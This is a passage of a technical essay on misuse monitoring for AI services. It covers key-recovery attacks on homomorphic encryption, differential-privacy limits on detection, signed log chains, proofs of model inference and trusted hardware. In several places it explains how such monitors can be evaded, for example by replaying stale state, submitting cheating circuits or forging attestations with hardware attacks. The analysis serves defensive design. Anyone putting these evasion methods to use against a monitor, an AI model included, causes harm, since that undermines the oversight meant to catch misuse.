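This equation contains no noise. The second ciphertext, which decrypts to 303, gives another. Together they reduce the million possible keys to two, (3, 7) and (503, 7), and a third equation would usually eliminate the wrong one. In a real scheme, one decrypted polynomial provides thousands of equations.

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) used this idea to recover keys from the main open-source CKKS libraries, often within seconds. The attack worked on ordinary results such as an average or a variance, and the attacker didn't have to deviate from the protocol. In one scenario in the paper, several hospitals pool encrypted records, and an investigator who receives a single permitted statistic may be able to decrypt every patient's file. Similarly, a provider that received approximate misuse scores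 could recover the key to the whole log.

CKKS meets the usual definition of security, but that definition covers only attackers who never see a decrypted result, and an alarm system has to show decrypted results to someone.

The standard remedy is to add random noise to each result before releasing it. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) proved that this works if the noise is large enough to cover the worst error the computation could produce. Typical settings needed about 75 bits of noise, or about 45 under a slightly relaxed definition of security, and the encrypted numbers need extra digits to make room for it. *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) showed that losing as little as two bits of additional precision is enough in many practical settings.

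Adding less noise, based on an estimate of the typical error rather than the worst case, is risky. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, recovered a key from OpenFHE, a popular library, using one shared result. Adjusting the noise to the error in each ciphertext fails too. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, broke within hours, on an average laptop, a version of CKKS that does this.

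Switching to an exact scheme such as BFV or TFHE would not remove the vulnerability, because these schemes occasionally decrypt to the wrong answer, and those errors reveal the noise. Li and Micciancio had considered exact schemes immune, but Cheon, Choe and colleagues showed otherwise in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*.

In the small example, suppose an attacker adds together a hundred copies of an encryption of 0 that has a noise of 4. The total noise is 400, so the result decrypts to 4, the noise in the original, instead of 0. Careful software would stop after twelve copies to keep the noise below the limit of 50. But some software assumes that the noises partly cancel out, as independent noises do. It would estimate a total of around 40 and allow the calculation. Cheon and colleagues used an attack of this kind to recover a key from OpenFHE's default version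 of BFV.

The attack on TFHE is much less practical when errors are rare. It used 256 errors, and one library's default settings produce an error about once in 2⁴⁰ bootstraps, or around once every 300 years on a single processor thread. However, another TFHE tool has a reported error rate of about one in 2¹⁷. At that rate, a server doing 864,000 lookups a day would get six or seven errors daily.

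All these attackers follow the rules, but a dishonest server can do more. Suppose the provider is allowed to decrypt only the alarm, and the result before rounding is 507, which decrypts to 5. The server doesn't know the 507, but it can find that adding 42 to the ciphertext still gives 5, while adding 43 gives 6. The original noise must therefore be 7, which gives the server another equation without noise. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues use this approach in *IND-CPAC* to recover the full key from practical exact schemes. Their example, an email provider that can decrypt only whether a message is spam, is almost the same as a misuse alarm. They propose requiring the server to prove that it computed the agreed function, and checking that proof before each decryption.

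Splitting the key so that the provider holds only part of it doesn't avoid the problem. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues found that threshold versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS are particularly exposed if the parties don't add the smudging noise described earlier. A one-bit alarm can be safe to release if they add that noise and the computation is properly checked.

### Random alarms

Even a perfectly computed alarm reveals something about the person it concerns. Differential privacy is the standard way to limit that, by making outputs partly random. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, define it roughly as follows. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

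Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

If ε is small, every output is almost equally likely under either dataset, so it reveals little about that person. Dwork and colleagues tend to think of values such as 0.01, 0.1 or sometimes ln 3 (about 1.1).

This creates a basic conflict with misuse detection:

1. Let *D* contain a misuser's log, and let *D*′ be the same except that a harmless log replaces it.
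2. Let *S* be the outputs in which that account raises an alarm.
3. The chance of an alarm under *D* is the recall. Under *D*′ it is the false-positive rate.
4. The definition therefore requires that recall ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
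| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 6.86 | About 950 | 95% |

At ε = 1, the rule would catch about one misuser in 370. In the population with 100 misusers among a million users, at most one alarm in 3,700 would be correct, compared with one in 10,000 if accounts were picked at random.

This limit applies to the output however the system produces it, so a better classifier can't overcome it. Accepting more false positives doesn't help much either. At ε = 1, the system could give the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. It would catch 73 of the 100 misusers but also flag about 269,000 innocent people.

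*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) describes a looser version of the definition with a second parameter, δ, which lets the system exceed the limit by a small probability. This raises the maximum recall by only δ, so a δ of one in a million makes no practical difference.

Auditors can also use the limit. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains that if a test does better than the inequality allows, the real ε must be higher than claimed. If a provider advertised a monitor with 95% recall, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and user-level privacy at ε = 1, at least one of those figures would be wrong.

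Repeated alarms weaken detection further because their ε values add up. If a user's total for a month is 1, each of thirty daily alarms gets about 0.03, which makes a misuser at most about 3% more likely than anyone else to trigger an alarm on a given day. Kairouz and colleagues show that the total can grow more slowly over many outputs if the designers accept a small δ, but the limit on recall still applies to the combined alarms.

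User-level differential privacy hides whether a particular person's log is harmless or abusive, which is what the provider wants to find out. It works much better for aggregate usage analysis, such as counting how many accounts matched a rule last month.

### Protecting single requests

Dwork and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, event-level privacy, which hides whether any single event took place. Their example is a website where people check whether they might have swine flu. Most people use it once, so hiding one visit protects almost everything the site knows about them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day gets much less protection, but this also makes it possible to detect misuse.

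Suppose a system counts the flagged requests in each block of a hundred, adds random noise and raises an alarm if the result is at least ten. Changing one request changes the count by at most one, so for ε = 1 the noise can come from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A user with two flagged requests per block would raise a false alarm about once in 6,000 blocks, and a user with twenty would go undetected about once in 44,000. The provider could detect heavy misuse, and anyone who had asked one embarrassing question could still plausibly deny it.

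The customer and the provider would have to generate the noise jointly. A provider that knew the noise could correct for it, and a dishonest customer who controlled the noise could choose values that suppressed the alarm.

Publishing the count after every request requires much more noise. Dwork and colleagues' continual counter adds noise to the counts for blocks of time of different lengths, so over 1,024 rounds each event falls into only about ten blocks. Even so, the typical error at ε = 1 is about 47, which is too large to tell reliably whether a count has passed a threshold of ten. The error grows slowly, reaching about 130 over a million rounds, so the method suits a count over a whole service better than a count over one user's log.

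The same counter also keeps noise in its stored state, so an intruder or a court that obtained the state once would learn little about any single event. Dwork and colleagues call this property "pan-privacy" and recommend it partly as protection against "mission creep", the pressure to use data beyond its original purpose. Repeated access weakens this protection, and they prove that protecting against *k* intrusions requires an error of at least about √*k*.

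Event-level privacy can allow accurate detection because a misuser's log usually differs from a harmless one in many requests. If the logs differ in *k* requests, applying the definition *k* times raises the limit on recall to *e*^(*k*ε) times the false-positive rate. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, seven differing requests are enough to allow 95% recall. An attacker who tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt sends far more than seven.

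In Houze's example, a user asks one question about a software weakness and another about remote access, so the log may differ from a harmless one in only two requests. Recall can then be at most 0.74%. Catching 95% of such users would require an ε of about 3.4 per request, and a single question could then make an alarm about thirty times more likely.

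## What can be proved about the log, the rule and the result

Encryption hides data, but it doesn't show that the data were genuine or that anyone computed on them correctly, so an alarm that reveals very little can still be wrong. In the small example with the secret key (3, 7), one ciphertext had *a* = (150, 621) and *b* = 100, and decrypted to 3. Anyone can make it decrypt to 2 instead by changing *b* to 0, without knowing the key or the message. Homomorphic encryption is useful because it allows ciphertexts to be changed, and Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, note that nearly all research on it assumes the server won't abuse this ability.

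A provider and a customer who don't trust each other need to know whether the log is genuine and complete, whether the server applied the agreed rule, and whether an alarm means misuse. Cryptography can help a lot with the first question and somewhat with the second, though the second takes extra computation. It can't determine whether an alarm means misuse.

### Is the log genuine and complete?

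If customers store their own logs, a front company could delete the incriminating records before the provider's software checks them. The provider can guard against this by keeping a commitment to the log, a short string that fixes the log's contents without revealing them.

The usual way to make a commitment is to add a random string to the data and put both through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash under a good function such as SHA-256, so nobody can later swap the data for something else. Without the random string, someone who suspected that a prompt was "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which matched.

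A hash chain extends this to a whole log by including each hash in the calculation of the next. As a toy version, start at 100, add each record to the previous value, square the result and keep the last three digits:

| Exchange | Record, as a number | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | (100 + 12)² = 12,544 | 544 |
| 2 | 47 | (544 + 47)² = 349,281 | 281 |
| 3 | 5 | (281 + 5)² = 81,796 | 796 |

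The provider could use a real hash chain like this:

1. After each exchange, its server picks a random string and computes the next chain value from the text, the random string and the previous value.
2. It signs the new value, together with the number of the exchange and the time, and sends the signature and the random string to the customer.
3. It deletes the text and the random string, and keeps only the latest chain value and exchange number for the account.
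4. When software later checks the customer's log, it recomputes the chain and compares the last value with the provider's.

If the customer drops exchange 2 from the toy log, the chain ends in 401 instead of 796. If it changes the 47 to a 2, the chain ends in 641. (The toy function is easy to cheat, because replacing the 47 with 865 also gives 281. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.)

The provider must store a small amount of data for each account, about 40 bytes. Otherwise the customer could delete the most recent records, say the last fifty, and present the older signature made just before those were added.

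The signatures protect the customer by stopping the provider from changing its own chain value and then accusing the customer of deleting something. They also let the customer prove what one disputed exchange contained by revealing that exchange, its random string and the previous chain value, while the rest of the log stays private. A dishonest provider could still sign an exchange that never happened, so a careful customer would sign each request too.

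Message franking, Facebook's method for verifying reports of abusive messages in encrypted Messenger chats, is a precedent. Facebook can't read the messages, and a recipient might invent one. The sender's app therefore hashes each message with a fresh key, then encrypts the message and key for the recipient. Facebook receives only the hash and the ciphertext, signs the hash, and passes the hash, signature and ciphertext to the recipient. A recipient who reports the message reveals it and the key to Facebook, which checks that the message and key produce the hash it signed. Facebook learns nothing about the contents of messages that nobody reports.

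The recipient mustn't be able to match the hash to a different message, and the sender mustn't be able to send abuse that the recipient can read but can't report. Facebook used a faster method for images and videos, and Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed in *Fast Message Franking* (2019) that it let a sender send abuse that the recipient couldn't report. This was possible because the encryption method, AES-GCM, lets someone build a single ciphertext that decrypts to two different images under two different keys.

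A customer could try the same trick with its log by giving a scanner a key that decrypts a record to harmless text. A chain over ciphertexts alone might not catch this. The provider avoids the problem by hashing the plaintext. It can do this because, unlike Facebook, it has the plaintext while the model is answering.

A drawback of signed logs is that a thief or a court that obtains one can prove to anyone that the conversations are real. Some later franking schemes produce evidence that only the chosen moderator can verify, and a provider could adopt that approach.

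Checking a hash chain is also harder when the monitor can't read the records. A garbled circuit would have to do the hashing itself, which takes tens of thousands of gates for every 64 bytes. By comparison, the circuit for the whole building-access rule that Henzinger's team tested had 7,127 gates. The hybrid design avoids hashing inside the circuit because the provider's server encrypts the scores and can put the ciphertexts themselves into the chain.

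Even a perfect chain covers only what passed through the provider's server. If the customer reports which employee sent a request, the chain preserves that claim whether or not it is true. It also can't include requests sent through another account.

### Did the server apply the agreed rule?

The customer in the hybrid design helps to decrypt each alarm but can't see what it is decrypting. *HE-OFT* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable in any system where clients help to decrypt a server's results. A client that could tell proper results from improper ones by looking at the ciphertexts could also break the encryption. A dishonest server could therefore submit part of the log in place of the alarm, and an honest customer would help to decrypt it.

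The customer needs evidence about how the server made the ciphertext. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this, because it lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement might be that the ciphertext is the result of running the rule with a given hash on the log with a given chain value.

Most modern proof systems use polynomials so that the checker doesn't have to repeat the whole computation. Suppose a server claims that (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) equals *x*² + 5*x* + 6. The checker picks a random value, say 10, and gets 156 on both sides. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of *x*, so if the checker chooses from two billion values, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. A proof system turns a long computation into polynomials. The server must commit to them before the random values are chosen, and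 the checker then tests them at those values. Random masks keep the tested values from revealing the data.

Verifiable homomorphic encryption combines such a proof with HE. This is difficult because the server has to prove the arithmetic on the ciphertexts, which is far larger than the arithmetic on the messages. Bootstrapping is especially hard to prove. *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*, from the HE software company Zama, describes an attempt to prove a single TFHE bootstrap directly, which ran out of memory at 128 gigabytes even with toy settings. Zama then split the bootstrap into its 600 to 700 repeated steps and proved them one at a time, with each proof also confirming the one before. That version runs on an ordinary laptop. Deo and Tremblay Thibault's *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (2026) makes the proofs smaller, but both proving and checking are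 much slower.

Other methods take less computation. The key holder can attach a secret tag to every encrypted input, and the server then computes on both the tags and the data. But only the key holder can make the tags, so, as Viand and colleagues point out, this doesn't suit a server that contributes its own data, such as a provider's secret weights. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) also presents attacks on some lightweight schemes.

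*Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) describes existing combinations of HE and proofs as "largely impractical for real-world deployment". It therefore covers only the multiplication of an encrypted list of numbers by a table of weights, which is the operation a simple classifier performs on an embedding. Checking the proof can take less work than doing the multiplication on plaintext. However, the weights are public, so the scheme wouldn't work for a secret rule, and it doesn't cover the comparison with a threshold. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles more general calculations in BFV and BGV.

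In the hybrid design, someone also has to show that the plaintext classifier produced the score. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model wrote a response. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system and explains that FlashProve normally proves one token per proof, whereas Sable proves a whole reply. One token is enough for a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe", but not for a monitor that writes out its reasoning first.

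FlashProve hides the weights, so a provider could use it with a secret classifier. Sable doesn't hide them, and Solberg calculates that repeated proofs could expose a private model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

Both systems have to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers before they can prove anything about it. Ordinary models calculate with rounded fractions, and the rounding can vary with how many requests a chip handles at once, so there is no single correct output to prove. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A provider that proves its classifier this way is running a slightly different classifier, and would need to measure that version's false-positive rate separately. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the replacement by checking that each operation rounds within set limits.

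### What the proofs cost

*ZKTorch* (2025) gives an idea of the computing resources needed for a small model on ordinary processors, since GPT-2 is about the same size as BERT-Base. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second for FlashProve.

| Reported by | What the proof covers | Time to make the proof |
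|---|---|---|
| Zama | One TFHE bootstrap | About 20 minutes on a cloud server |
| Zhang and colleagues | A BFV or BGV calculation with about a million gates | 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | Encrypted numbers multiplied by public weights | 0.6 to 102 seconds, depending on size |
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2 running on plaintext | 10 minutes |
| Solberg | A 32-billion-parameter model reading 4,096 tokens of plaintext | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
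| Pogorelec | A 400-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens of plaintext | About 9 seconds on one H100, averaged over a batch |

TFHE could perform a bootstrap in under a tenth of a second in 2016, so proving one takes at least 12,000 times as long as performing it. If each account's daily check needs three lookups, the proofs take an hour per account. Checking 10,000 accounts would then require more than 400 cloud servers running all day.

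The BFV and BGV figures are much better. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier systems took 2.27 and 9.26 hours for a calculation of the same size. Their test circuit had sixteen layers of multiplication, and comparing a sliding-window total with its threshold takes at least fourteen. If each check took as long as the test circuit, checking 10,000 accounts once a day would need between 42 and 83 processor cores. At 30 megabytes each, the proofs would take up about 300 gigabytes a day. That is a lot of computing and storage for one yes-or-no answer per account, but a bank or a law firm could afford it.

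Proofs about plaintext models have improved even faster. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that such proofs still took thousands of times as much computation as running the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, and that the only earlier system to prove the same model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its integer model.

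At FlashProve's speed, proofs for a million exchanges of 1,024 tokens would occupy 108 H100s for a day, which is about 0.8 cents per exchange at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Running the small BERT-Base classifier on ciphertext took 174 H100s for exchanges an eighth as long. If the provider already has the plaintext, running a very large model on it and proving the result is cheaper than running a small model under encryption.

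In the hybrid design, these proofs would show that a model gave a certain output, but the customer would also need a separate proof that the server encrypted that same output. No proof can show that the server deleted its copy of the text. The proof software could also contain mistakes. Pogorelec writes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a computer-checked protocol and running code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match.

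### Catching a dishonest customer

In the garbled-circuit protocols, the customer builds the circuit, so the provider needs assurance that it is correct. The front company could send a circuit that always outputs "no alarm". Protocols that are secure against malicious parties prevent this, often with a technique called cut-and-choose.

The customer garbles, say, forty copies of the circuit. The provider picks twenty at random, and the customer reveals every label in them so the provider can check every gate. The customer hasn't put its data into those copies, so they reveal nothing about the log. The provider then evaluates the other twenty and accepts the majority answer.

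The customer can force a false answer only if at least eleven of the twenty copies that the provider evaluates are bad. If exactly eleven of the forty are bad, the chance that the provider opens none of them is about 1 in 14,000, and more bad copies would make it smaller. However, the customer has to garble forty circuits every round, and the protocol needs further checks to make sure that the customer uses the same data in each.

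Covert security is a compromise that needs less computation but catches each attempt to cheat only with some fixed probability. For example, the provider could have a one-in-ten chance each round of asking the customer to open the circuit instead of evaluating it. If the opened circuit is correct, the customer garbles a new one. These checks add only about 11% to the number of circuits.

If each cheat has a 0.1 chance of detection and the rounds are independent, a customer who cheats in *n* rounds escapes with probability 0.9ⁿ:

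| Rounds with cheating | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

A company that hides misuse every day will almost certainly be caught within a few months, but someone who needs to suppress only one alarm, perhaps after two questions like those in Houze's example, will probably go undetected.

Covert security also depends on the cheater having something to lose. A bank that cheats once in a year risks its contract and reputation for a small gain, but the front company risks only an account, and may already have opened another. The provider could raise the detection rate to one half by opening half the circuits on average, but this would double the work, and a single attempt to cheat would still succeed half the time.

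Adding these checks to a rule with a memory is hard. Henzinger and colleagues mention a protocol by Liu, Wang and Yu that evaluates a hidden function many times with covert security, but it can't carry a hidden state from one round to the next, as a weekly total requires. In the chained circuits described earlier, the provider already holds one label for every bit of the total. If the customer opened the next day's circuit for inspection, the provider would learn which labels mean 0 and 1, and could read the total. A secure version would need separate labels for the circuits the customer opens, and a way to show that the total in the remaining circuit is still correct.

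Cut-and-choose doesn't carry over easily to HE either. Viand and colleagues explain that it relies on back-and-forth messages, whereas an HE server normally works alone. But random checks can work for a classifier on plaintext. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to every intermediate value in a model's calculation, then reveals only those along selected paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model with an older system. However, the server also has to reveal the weights along each path, so every check would reveal a little of a secret rule.

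### Does an alarm mean misuse?

A provider could adopt a rule that raises an alarm for every account and attach a valid proof to each alarm. A more plausible rule might flag every nurse who asks about overdoses. The proof would then confirm that the nurse asked and that the server applied the rule, but not that the nurse intended to poison anyone.

Someone therefore has to judge the rule itself, which is difficult if the provider wants to keep it secret. The provider can at least commit to the rule in advance by publishing a hash of its code, weights and threshold. Every later proof refers to that hash, so the provider can't adjust the rule after an embarrassing alarm. If all customers see the same hash, the provider also can't use a special rule against one of them.

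The hash needs a random string here too. Suppose the rule is a weighted sum of four counts, as in the earlier example. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100, there are a million possible rules. Without the random string, a customer could hash them all and find the right one in about a second.

An outside auditor could receive the rule confidentially, check it against the published hash and run it on test logs. The auditor would use staged attacks to measure how much misuse the rule catches, and harmless logs to measure how often it raises false alarms. The harmless logs should include plenty from nurses, security testers and novelists, because an average over all users can hide a high false-alarm rate for a small group.

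The auditor could also look for a hidden purpose by running the rule on pairs of logs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the user mentions an opposition politician. If the mention changes whether the rule raises an alarm in 1% of such pairs, testing 300 pairs gives the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. But the auditor has to think of testing for that politician, and a rule that reacts to one secret phrase would pass every test that doesn't contain the phrase. If the rule is a weighted sum, the auditor can do better by calculating exactly which embeddings would raise the score most. No comparable method gives a complete answer for a large neural network.

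The test logs should be kept secret from the provider, which could otherwise tune the rule to pass. The auditor could also open ordinary accounts and send staged attacks through the live system. A server that computes only on ciphertexts can't identify these tests from their content, so the provider would struggle to run the rule correctly only for the auditor. In the hybrid design, the classifier processes the unencrypted text and might be able to identify them.

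Results like these hold for one version of the rule. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that proving which version of a model is running is useful because it lets outsiders tell whether an earlier evaluation still applies. For a misuse rule, the provider would have to publish a new hash after each update, and the auditor would have to repeat the tests. Attackers may change their methods within days, so the provider would be under pressure to update the rule before the auditor had tested the new version.

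The provider could also reveal each rule some time after retiring it. Customers that kept their logs could then run the old rule themselves and check every alarm it had raised. They would discover an abusive rule too late to prevent its use, but the prospect of discovery might deter the provider from using one. This works only if the old rule doesn't help attackers evade its replacement, which is more plausible for a list of addresses than for a classifier whose next version differs by a few weeks of training.

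Neither proofs nor tests help when the deciding fact is not in the log. In the security tester's case, that fact is whether the bank gave permission, so someone still has to ask the bank.

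## Trusted hardware and customer-held keys: what providers offer now

The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 leave it mostly to the customer to check whether activity that sets off an alarm was authorized, as a bank's security test might be. In both systems, the provider's software reads the log, and the customer's protection comes from controlling the storage, the keys or who sees the results. Neither announcement mentions homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation. A trusted execution environment would add a way to check what the provider's software does.

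### Running the rule inside a TEE

A TEE protects a program from the rest of the machine it runs on. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI counts even the cloud company's most privileged software as untrusted, including the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several customers. The processor encrypts the TEE's data before writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it only to compute on it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even when an attacker has taken over the operating system.

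A provider could use a TEE to monitor an encrypted log like this:

1. An auditor inspects the program that contains the rule and gives the customer its hash.
2. A machine loads the program into a TEE. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the program creates a new public key and a matching private key.
3. The processor signs the hash and the public key, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
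4. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's. If they match, it encrypts the log's key under the program's public key.
5. The program fetches the log, decrypts it inside the TEE and runs the rule.
6. It sends the provider a signed bit, encrypts whatever state it needs for the next round, and erases everything else.

This solves several problems that made HE and MPC awkward. The alarm goes straight to the provider without giving it the key to the log. The customer doesn't build the circuit, so it can't replace it with one that always outputs "no alarm". The program can also run a quick check first, or use a language model that writes out its reasoning, because inside the TEE it works on plaintext. (If it runs the careful check only on suspicious logs, though, the machine's operator may be able to tell from the timing which logs those were.)

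Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using trusted hardware to protect the data a model processes and using it to protect the model itself. A misuse monitor needs both kinds of protection because it handles the customer's secret log and, usually, a detection rule that the provider keeps secret.

Whoever runs the machine could prevent an alarm by giving the program an old copy of its saved state. For example, the rule that adds up flagged requests and raises an alarm at 20 should trigger on the third day for an account with 4, 9 and 8 flagged requests on successive days, a total of 21. But if they kept a copy of the encrypted state from the end of the first day and supplied it again on the third, the program would decrypt a total of 4, add 8 and get 12. The program would accept the old state because its encryption is genuine. To prevent this, the provider could number each state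 and remember the latest number.

A language model also needs a GPU, which requires its own attestation. CENSUS, a security company, tested machines on Google Cloud that combine Intel processors with Nvidia H100 GPUs. CENSUS used attestation services from both manufacturers, so a customer relying on such a machine has to trust Intel and Nvidia as well as the program's auditor.

### Private Cloud Compute and OpenPCC

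Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. The servers delete the request after answering and have no remote login that would let staff see it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

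OpenPCC, an open-source framework from Confident Security, applies similar ideas to servers that other companies can run. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also uses TEEs, and Meta promises that sharing messages with the service doesn't make them available to Meta or WhatsApp.

These designs work well for answering requests privately, but they make it hard to detect misuse over time. Applying a rule that covers a week requires some record of that week and information about which requests came from the same account. Private Cloud Compute deliberately keeps neither. A provider could add an encrypted running state for each account and let the attested program update it, but the servers would then hold data that attackers might want to steal.

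### What a TEE costs

In 2024 the company Phala Network ran language models on H100s with and without the protection. For most typical requests, protection reduced performance by less than 7%, and with large models and long texts the difference nearly disappeared. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as they move between the processor and the GPU, which then computes on plaintext at its usual speed.

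The BERT-Base classifier discussed earlier could check a million short exchanges in plaintext for about $6. An overhead of 7% would add 42 cents. A small model may have a higher overhead, because it does less computation for each piece of data it receives, but even a doubled cost would be only $12. Running the same classifier under HE cost about $12,500.

TEEs therefore add far less overhead than any other way of letting a program read a log while hiding the log from the machine's operator. They do this by relying on an assumption about hardware instead of a mathematical one, and researchers have repeatedly broken that hardware's security.

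### Attacks on the hardware

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access, and a $50 circuit board between the processor and older DDR4 memory | Data from Intel TEEs, and false attestations from AMD ones |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access, DDR4 memory and less than $1,000 of equipment | A key that signs attestations for Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE |
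| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment | Attestation keys from machines with newer DDR5 memory |
| StackWarp (2026) | Control of the host software on an AMD machine, but no physical access | The ability to disrupt a protected program and extract secrets from it |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that processors, to save time, encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who records the traffic between processor and memory can therefore see when a value repeats and use those repetitions to recover a signing key. HE schemes avoid this weakness by using fresh randomness for every encryption.

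A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a single stolen log, because the thief can make an ordinary computer pass as a TEE running the approved program, and the customer's key server will send it the key to the log. TEE.fail also demonstrated forged attestations that made an AI program appear to have Nvidia's GPU protection when it had none. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from particular machines in known data centres.

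Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these out of scope for their TEEs. That is reasonable for a customer worried about remote intruders, but it is less reassuring when the concern is the provider itself, because a provider that runs its own data centre has full physical access to the hardware.

Putting the machine in the customer's building reverses the problem, because a customer that is a front company could open the machine, read the secret rule and forge an attested "no alarm". A machine at an independent cloud company works better, because an attack then requires either the cloud company's help or a successful break-in. Complete independence is hard to find, though, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

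StackWarp shows that keeping people away from the hardware isn't always enough. AMD released fixes, and a customer's key server can refuse machines that haven't installed them, but it can't screen for flaws that nobody has reported yet.

### Keys that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer customers control of encryption keys, but this control is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, which is separate from Private Safety Processing, is a typical example. OpenAI says it generates a data key, while the customer manages a master key through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

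In this kind of system, the data key encrypts the content and the master key encrypts the data key. To read a record, the provider's software sends the encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which decrypts it and sends it back. The master key never leaves the customer's account.

The customer's key service can record each request for a data key. But once the software has the key, it can decrypt everything encrypted under it, and the customer's record shows only the request, not what was decrypted. If the software makes thousands of requests a day, as a scanner might, one improper request would be hard to notice.

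A TEE would fill this gap. The large cloud companies' key services can already require an attestation before they release a key, so a customer could allow only one approved program to decrypt. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement mentions this condition.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In its preview of 19 August 2026, OpenAI described customer-controlled storage as the arrangement for ZDR. It was still developing the version that stores content on its own infrastructure under customer-controlled keys.

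OpenAI wants to detect attacks that unfold over several conversations, as well as people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or coordinate across accounts. It also wants to detect when an AI agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. In that case the user may have done nothing wrong and would presumably welcome the alert.

OpenAI's automated systems review the stored records. The text is in plaintext on OpenAI's servers while the model answers, and almost certainly again during that review. The preview and the retention sections of OpenAI's developer documentation don't mention HE, MPC or running the review inside a TEE, though they refer customers to a white paper and a setup guide for technical details. Tetali's team at OpenAI does work on TEE hardware. HE would be an extraordinary choice here because it requires so much computation and OpenAI's model has already processed the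 text in plaintext.

The system may not store every exchange. OpenAI's documentation on the related Private Retention setting says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Convective describes the same selection for the ZDR version.

Sampling could make it harder to connect requests that look harmless separately. Suppose OpenAI keeps a random 10% of the requests that its classifier doesn't flag. If someone asks one unremarkable question about a software weakness and another about remote access, the chance that OpenAI keeps both is only 1%. OpenAI hasn't said that it samples this way. It could instead sample whole accounts, or set its classifier to flag anything that might later become relevant. The customer would need to know the sampling method to judge how much protection the stored records provide.

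OpenAI can use the category and severity it receives to decide whether to act. Its staff don't see the underlying content unless the customer chooses to share it.

### The exceptions to zero retention

A ZDR agreement can leave more behind than its name suggests. OpenAI's documentation describes several settings:

| Setting | Content kept for monitoring | Can OpenAI staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
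| Default | Prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | Yes |
| ZDR | None, apart from the images described below | No |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Records in storage the customer controls | Only if the customer shares them |
| Private Retention | Encrypted records on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
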